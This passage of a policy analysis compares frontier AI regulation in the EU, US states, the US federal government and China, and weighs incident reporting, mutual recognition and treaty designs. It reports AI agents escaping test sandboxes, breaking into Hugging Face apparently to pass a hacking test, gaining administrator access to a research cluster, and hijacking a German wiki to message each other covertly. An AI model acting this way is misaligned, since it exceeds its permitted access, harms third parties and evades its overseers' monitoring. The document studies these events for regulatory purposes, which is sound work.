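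As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case under the Act's rules for models. The most likely first targets are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. In November the Commission asked them how many incidents had happened, where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

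Any case will have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission could argue that a company with models already on the market failed to assess the risks of its internal research. If it loses, the EU will have little power over the period when developers first discover what a model can do, even though companies can cause accidents in Europe during that period, as the summer's incidents showed.

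### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the start of enforcement.

For frontier developers, the Omnibus mostly strengthened supervision. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and the model inside it, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Previously, 27 national authorities might each have examined such a product. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The AI Office can also inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies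 and impose penalties that grow until a company complies. According to law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it can also recover its costs when it establishes a violation.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. All three chose disclosure combined with risk management, and Illinois added an audit.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers above its compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model, and those also above its revenue threshold must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the security of model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the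 company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see whether it loosened a limit before a release.

The law largely lets the developer decide what its framework contains, but requires the developer to follow it. A company that breaks its published promises, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a modest sum for a frontier developer. Penalizing broken promises also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break.

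New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. It has already opened a register for these developers. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York's cap rises to $3 million for later ones. The laws differ most in their reporting deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A short deadline helps officials contain an ongoing attack, but early reports will contain guesses, so New York will need a simple way for companies to correct them.

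Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which gives auditors time to train staff and agree on methods. California and New York require no such audit, although California makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Since a developer is unlikely to run its safety programme differently in each state, regulators elsewhere may learn from the Illinois audits how well the published frameworks work in practice.

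The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a model's escape from its developer's control or the theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer in that way. This is a serious gap, since such break-ins are the clearest warnings developers have had so far.

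### Federal pre-emption

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). Congress has not passed such a law for frontier AI, so the state laws stand. In December 2025 President Trump tried to weaken them by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and telling agencies to use federal funding to pressure states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these steps, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. EPIC is right on the basic point, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers, but a court or Congress has to set the state law aside.

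A draft federal bill published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, leading developers would have undergone audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the plan within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Yet two audits a year would have been stricter than anything California or New York requires, so whether pre-emption weakens regulation depends on what replaces the state laws.

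*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a September 2026 Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the fine for a violation would reach California's maximum after four days and then exceed it. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The president can still veto a bill, so developers have reason to plan for the state deadlines.

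### The federal government's voluntary framework

The federal government has chosen testing before release, which is voluntary on paper. The president's order of 2 June 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concentrates on cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which they can choose together with officials. The public release may come well after this early release to selected companies.

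The order sets no penalty for refusing and does not require licenses. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not have required licenses without authority from an existing or new act of Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. The export-control order of 12 June kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE.

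Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these interventions amount to licensing. Groups that disagree about much else had already reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, calls it involuntary pre-approval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. A developer that has seen a rival lose its newest product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate, even if the order describes cooperation as voluntary.

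As a licensing system, however, this one lacks most of what makes an ordinary licence predictable: published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June withdrawal as arbitrary, apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

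There are reasons for some of this. The government could act within a day, while a new licensing law might have taken years. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, and for foreign attackers to learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can contest it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether two similar models received the same treatment. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also focuses on the framework's secrecy. Another order to withdraw a model after release would suggest that the early review had missed something or that officials had not used it.

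### China

China comes closest to requiring a licence before release, but only for services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers generally complete registration before launching a service. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

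The assessment is unusually specific. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks and requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. But the risks are mostly about content. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", nine under discrimination, and most of the others under commercial misconduct or personal rights. A high score is therefore little evidence of whether a model can help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

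A second set of rules, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must add a visible or audible notice where the content could mislead people, and must embed hidden information about the content's origin in the file. Online platforms must check for these marks. The EU introduced comparable duties in August 2026, although providers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

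The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train and test a model internally before the measures apply. They probably also do not cover publishing a model's weights for people abroad to download. Several of China's best developers publish their weights, so the measures leave out much of what worries other governments about Chinese models.

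New legislation could change this. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards would presumably cover training and internal testing. The plan's effect will depend on whether the duties begin before a public launch and whether the required tests include dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content.

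### What one developer owes in each place

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and offers it as a chatbot in the EU, the United States and China. The developer has signed the EU Code of Practice. The table lists its main duties from January 2027.

| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | US federal government | China | Overlap or conflict |
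|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Notify the Commission and submit a model report | Publish a model report (California) and register (New York) | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Pass a security assessment and register | Overlap: many of the same safety tests can serve the EU and the states. China's content tests are separate. |
| Safety framework | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, published | None by law | No direct equivalent | Overlap: one framework can serve both, with secrets removed from the public version. |
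| Outside checks | External evaluators, with exceptions | Annual audit from 2028 (Illinois) | Classified tests by agreement | Assessment before launch | Partial overlap: an evaluator tests the model, while an auditor also examines the company. |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No general duty for models | 4 hours for most operators after a significant cyber incident | Conflicting deadlines and definitions |
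| Labelling AI content | Yes | Not in these three laws | No general duty | Yes | Overlap in purpose, but different technical formats |
| Strongest sanction | 3% of turnover, or removal from the market | $1 million per violation (California), up to $3 million for repeats (New York) | Export controls, on a disputed legal basis | Suspension of the service | A product can disappear in one market and stay on sale in another. |

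For incident reports, a developer can follow the shortest deadline and send the same first notice everywhere, but the definitions of a reportable incident are harder to reconcile. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, but California's definition may not cover that hack. A developer can report more than a law requires, but its lawyers may advise against it if the report could lead to a lawsuit.

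China's content rules, by contrast, give developers a reason to make separate versions of a model, because a model trained to refuse political questions in China would be a poor product in France. The developer then has to test each version, since further training that makes a model refuse some questions can change how it responds to others.

The most serious conflict is between American secrecy and European access. If the NSA's classified tests show that a model is unexpectedly good at hacking, the EU Act still requires the developer to assess that risk and explain it to the AI Office, but US secrecy law may forbid the developer to pass on the finding. An export order like the one in June, which barred all foreign nationals, would make the conflict worse, because European officials can now require access to a model and the developer would break American law by granting it. This conflict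 did not arise in June because the AI Office did not get that power until August.

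## Making national regulators' work count across borders

A developer that sells a model in several markets often has to prove much the same thing to each regulator in a different format. Regulators can reduce this duplication without a treaty. They usually begin by agreeing on terms and forms, and accept each other's results only much later because doing so takes more legal authority and trust.

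| Step | Authority a regulator needs | Usual obstacle | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Power to interpret or amend the terms in its law | Liability, since a wider definition means more reports | Three US states share a definition of a critical incident; the EU has its own |
| Shared reporting form | Power to prescribe a form and accept a foreign one | Liability and trade secrets | Separate EU and OECD forms |
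| Technical standards | Power to treat a standard as evidence of compliance | Slow committees | General standards exist; few cover frontier models |
| Joint testing | Access to the model | National security and unequal skill | Three exercises by a network of institutes |
| Exchange of confidential findings | An agreement that protects the information abroad | Trade secrets and state secrecy | EU law allows it; some US state laws restrict it |
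| Mutual recognition | Power to rely on a foreign authority's work | Unequal competence, and doubt over who answers for mistakes | None for frontier models |

### Definitions and forms

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. OpenAI eventually reported the incident, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it had not reported another, known as RubyGems. The AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

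The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, offers a way round this problem by distinguishing an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly cause it. Under a law with both categories, a developer could report the wiki as a hazard without anyone first having to prove harm.

Agencies can settle some of these questions through guidance, but only a legislature can change a definition written into a statute. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends giving agencies a narrow power to refine the definitions as they learn which events matter. Companies will still worry that a report could be used against them. The European Commission's template for serious incidents makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*,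 but that assurance does not bind an American court.

A shared form for reporting AI incidents is easiest to introduce before each country has built its own system. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's draft form for high-risk systems, a separate category under the AI Act, is already meant to align with the OECD's common reporting framework, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page on the draft. Regulators could agree on core questions (which model was involved, what happened, when, who was affected and whether it is still going on) and let each country add its own.

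The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework applies the same idea to companies' safety practices. Since 2025, the OECD has published developers' answers to a common questionnaire on how they follow the G7 code of conduct, including how they evaluate risks, protect their models and handle incidents. This gives officials in Tokyo and Ottawa the same answers to compare. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. Political support also looks weak. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framework was updated in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process.

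A newer commitment is broader but no more binding. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to its publisher. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way. They also promised to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not commit to creating one. The United States, China and the EU as a body did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

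### Technical standards

A technical standard turns a general duty, such as "assess the risks", into a procedure that a company can follow and an auditor can check. Regulators in different countries can refer to the same standard without copying each other's laws. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

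European standards for the AI Act, however, have been late. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their work, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. For now, the EU's Code of Practice takes the place of standards for frontier models.

The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. It doesn't limit what a model can do, so a certified company could still release a dangerous one. Trade law gives governments little reason to adopt such standards. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical standards applies only to goods, while many AI standards concern services. Brookings also warns that China and the West could end up with separate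 sets of standards.

Standards for measurement are more promising than standards for acceptable risk. Countries can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if they never agree on how much is too much. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. One that allows ten independent attempts will report about 65%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. Both results are correct, but a regulator comparing them could easily think they came from different models.

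### The institute network and its joint tests

Government AI institutes have worked together on this problem since November 2024 through a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network develops test methods and has no power to approve or stop a model.

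The network has run three joint tests:

- In November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering accurately from a given text, and in several languages.
- In February 2025, they tested whether two open-weight models followed safety rules equally well in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. AI graders also sometimes disagreed with human ones, so an institute that relies on automatic grading may misjudge a model in a language its staff do not speak.
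- In July 2025, they tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. The main aim was to improve the tests, so the results say little about how safe the models were.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose tests, which settings and scoring make results comparable, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what records to keep. An institute that follows the guidance should at least report how many attempts it allowed.

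The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does take part in the network's discussions and hosted its December 2025 meeting. NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, says the center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

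Access to unreleased models is the hardest part of joint testing. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. British testers lost nothing permanently, but the episode showed that their early access depends on another government's goodwill.

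The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis, and its right of access extends to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But it has few people to use its powers. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The office could ease this shortage by commissioning evaluators who also work for other governments' institutes, so that several regulators could use the same test.

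### Exchanging confidential findings

Regulators often cannot publish their most useful findings, such as a way to defeat a model's safeguards. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this route. They also criticise some American state laws for restricting what state agencies may share about companies' internal use of models, even though the federal government may be the only body able to act on that information.

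Trade secrets are easier to protect than state secrets when regulators share findings. A regulator can usually share the method, the result and its confidence in the result without sharing the developer's code. Canada's institute proposes a similar approach to publication, in which evaluators disclose their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of attacks. State secrets are harder because governments normally forbid recipients to pass on classified information without the originator's consent. If the AI Office received a classified warning under those terms, it could not send it to the 27 member states without that consent.

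Two governments can often coordinate more easily than ten. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges are valuable because an official who has worked in another institute knows how far to trust its reports.

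### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents, and that it linked them to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role publicly on 21 July.

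Several authorities might have expected a report. The dates in the table assume that OpenAI's deadlines ran from 20 July.

| Authority | Rule | Who would report | Deadline | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act, with the Code of Practice | OpenAI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (25 July) | Disputed |
| California's emergency services office | SB 53 | OpenAI | 15 days (4 August) | Doubtful |
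| European data protection authorities | GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Hugging Face | 72 hours after learning of the breach | Only if it affected personal data under EU law |
| European cybersecurity authorities | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hugging Face | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller one | Only if the company was within its scope |

New York and Illinois had passed reporting laws, but neither had taken effect, and there was no general federal duty to report. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion met every condition for reportable deception under California's law, especially the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

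Lawyers and policy experts also disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably did not, because the Act exempts pre-market testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model meant for customers, also took part. The case for a duty to report would have been weaker if the research model had acted alone.

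Officials confirmed that OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, according to Reuters's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's first notice therefore met the five-day deadline, if that deadline applied. Hugging Face informed law enforcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). California keeps SB 53 reports out of public records, so outsiders cannot request a copy to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

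A shared procedure would have made some difference after 16 July. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, while OpenAI had the records that could identify the intruder. If a regulator had passed Hugging Face's warning to every frontier developer that day and asked them to check their own tests, OpenAI might have found its agents up to three days earlier. That could have mattered because on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The procedure would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already happened.

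A common duty to report near misses might have done more. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this. If developers had had to report every unplanned internet connection during a test, someone at OpenAI would have been responsible for collecting such observations, and a regulator could have asked other developers whether they had seen the same thing. The report might still have been misread or ignored.

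Near-miss reporting would also produce many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic summaries for less serious events, with rapid notice only where officials may need to act. A shared system needs to protect what it collects. A report describing an unrepaired software flaw would be valuable to any intelligence service that received it, so the first notice should leave out technical details, which can follow once the software's maker has fixed it.

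### Mutual recognition in medicines and aviation

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another's test, audit or certificate as its own. This can save developers a lot of time. If five countries each tested a new model for 30 days, one after another, the developer would wait 150 days, compared with 30 if they all accepted one test.

Drug factory inspection is a useful precedent because the factories, like AI developers, have secrets that inspectors must see. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections but never fully carried out the agreement. American officials would have had to judge the inspectors of every member state, and had no settled way to share trade secrets with those inspectors. In 2012, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearer authority to rely on capable foreign inspectors. In 2017, the two sides signed a new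 confidentiality commitment and revised the agreement. The FDA then accepted member states as it finished assessing them, beginning with eight in November 2017 and reaching all 28 in July 2019.

The arrangement now spares many factories a second inspection and frees inspectors for countries where they know less about the manufacturers, though each side can still inspect a factory itself. But recognising every member state took 21 years from the first agreement, even though both sides had practised this kind of inspection for decades, whereas regulators of frontier AI are still working out how to test agents.

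Aviation shows how recognition can fail. European and American regulators rely heavily on each other's approval of new aircraft, which has saved much duplicate work in an industry with an excellent safety record. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and Europe accepted the aircraft largely on the basis of the FAA's review. But the FAA had delegated much of that review to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not fully explained a flight-control system that could repeatedly push the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

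China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Other regulators had recognised the FAA's certification, which spread its mistake around the world, but they had kept the power to ground the aircraft themselves and did so before the FAA. Europe then carried out its own review and let the aircraft return two months after the United States did, with additional conditions. An AI regulator that accepts a foreign safety assessment should also know which parts the developer wrote itself, which in most current regimes is most of the assessment.

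### Preventing a race to the laxest regulator

Critics object that recognition gives every developer a reason to go to the most lenient regulator, whose standard then becomes everyone's. This has happened with medical devices, which need approval from only one private certifier, chosen by the manufacturer, to be sold throughout the EU. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with known design faults and found a certifier willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of certifiers.

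The simplest safeguard is to stop developers from choosing which institute tests their models. Countries could recognise only tests by the institute in the developer's home country, or by one they had agreed on in advance. For frontier models the first option would usually mean the American institute, and other governments may not want to depend on a body that openly promotes American interests. A joint team would take longer to organise, but governments would find it easier to trust.

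Regulators can also recognise each other's evidence without recognising each other's decisions. For example, Britain could measure a model's hacking ability, and the EU could accept the measurement but decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. A lenient British decision would then have no effect in the EU. This would save less time than full recognition, but it would avoid most of the duplicate testing and not require the two sides to agree on how much risk to accept.

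A regulator can detect a careless partner institute by repeating some of its tests. If the regulator repeats one in five at random, and ten of the partner's tests are faulty, it has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the faulty ones. With only three faulty tests, the chance falls to 49%. Few frontier models appear each year, so random checks would take too long to expose a careless partner. Regulators would do better to repeat a small part of every test, concentrating on the most dangerous abilities.

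An agreement needs a minimum standard, an assessment of each institute before it joins, and a right to suspend recognition at once. Regulators should consider using that right if developers start to favour one institute, if its pass rate is much higher than others' for similar models, or if repeated tests give different results. Suspension is politically awkward between allies, so it helps to agree in advance which results will trigger it automatically.

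## Designing an international agreement and the body that runs it

Mutual recognition helps only where governments already have similar rules. An international agreement could require governments to adopt similar rules. Its drafters have to settle who joins, what members promise, who checks compliance, who makes decisions and what happens after a breach.

Four proposals cover most of the possible designs. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest certifying countries and restricting trade with uncertified ones. Belfield would combine an inspection agency with an agreement on who may buy advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits of the largest models and a power to stop their development. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would halt progress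 in frontier AI.

| | Certification | Agency and chip agreement | Audits | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that meets the standard, perhaps starting with a few | Probably the United States and its allies | Must include the United States and China | Led by the United States and China, open to all |
| Main promise | License frontier developers and restrict trade with uncertified countries | Meet common standards and sell advanced chips only to countries that do | Audit models above a compute threshold | Ban large training runs and keep chips in monitored sites |
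| Who checks developers | National regulators | National regulators and an international agency | Government AI institutes and private auditors | An international body with American and Chinese inspectors |
| After a breach | Loss of certification, and so of markets and chips | Loss of access to advanced chips | The developer's government must stop the project | Sanctions, loss of hardware, force as a last resort |

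The body that runs an agreement can have a limited set of functions. Trager and colleagues compare existing organisations by function. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards, inspects sites and tracks nuclear material, but it can only refer violations to the UN Security Council. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gathers scientific knowledge and has no power over anyone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research. One AI organisation could combine several of these functions, but it would have a conflict of interest if it built frontier models while inspecting other developers.

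### Certifying countries

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train the largest model yet. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, it would deal only with South Korea's regulator. The company and the project would each need a licence, and so would the operator of any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. A new International AI Organization would check whether South Korea had passed the required laws and could enforce them, but it would not examine the model. Small countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf.

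Members would enforce certification through trade, by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law. This addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a violator takes effort and each member would rather leave it to the others. Under this arrangement, the punishment would follow automatically unless a government acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a very large market left.

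Similar systems exist for aviation, shipping and banking. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is good evidence that the lists change laws, but not that they reduce money laundering, which is very hard to measure.

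The import ban is the weakest part of the plan because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a car or write its software, whereas airport officials know which country an aircraft comes from. An engineer in a certified country could also download an open-weight model from an uncertified one and leave no trace of it in the product. A ban limited to AI services and to products sold as AI would be much easier to enforce, but it would give uncertified countries less reason to change their rules.

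### An agency and an agreement on chips

Belfield would give the international body a larger role. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies meet them, and help members benefit from AI. The South Korean company would notify its government before training and submit a risk assessment, and the agency could eventually inspect the data centre itself. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar rule for nuclear material.

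Both institutions would grow in stages. The agency would start by comparing companies' published promises with what they do, and would add inspections last. The chip agreement would start with a register of sales and transfers, which would need reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Members would then add a record of who is responsible for each chip, so that the last recorded holder would be accountable for a missing one. Belfield expected the agency to develop out of the network of government AI institutes, but that network has since concentrated on measurement, so an inspectorate is less likely to grow out of it.

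Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one that includes it, because of general rivalry, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could set rules for the allies and for countries that want their chips, but it would have no authority over China's AI industry, the second most important. He responds that the agreement would at least offer China renewed access to chips if it accepted checks. That offer was more attractive in 2024, when he proposed it, than it is now that China can buy some advanced chips under licence and has ordered few of them.

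Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build the largest models together. He argues for it partly on grounds of cost, projecting that the largest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could risk. This argument is much weaker now that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone secures up to five gigawatts.

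The case based on safety and legitimacy is stronger, because one project under several democratic governments would have less reason to rush than competing companies do. Belfield compares the joint project with private and purely national ones on seven qualities, and ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and it is especially doubtful that China would see an American-led project that deliberately excludes it as the least hostile of the three.

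### Audits with the power to pause

Under the treaty Scholefield and colleagues recommend, government AI institutes would set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They would test the South Korean company's model several times during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the company's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, South Korea would have to make the company pause. The same rules would apply to a military project or an international laboratory.

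The treaty's effect largely depends on who bears the burden of proof. The British institute acknowledged in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, so if developers had to prove safety, hardly any model would pass and the treaty would amount to a ban. Requiring the institutes to prove that a model was dangerous would mean the treaty caught only the dangers that someone had thought to test for.

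Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes may ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires a power plant's risk of reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for an AI model that behaves in new ways.

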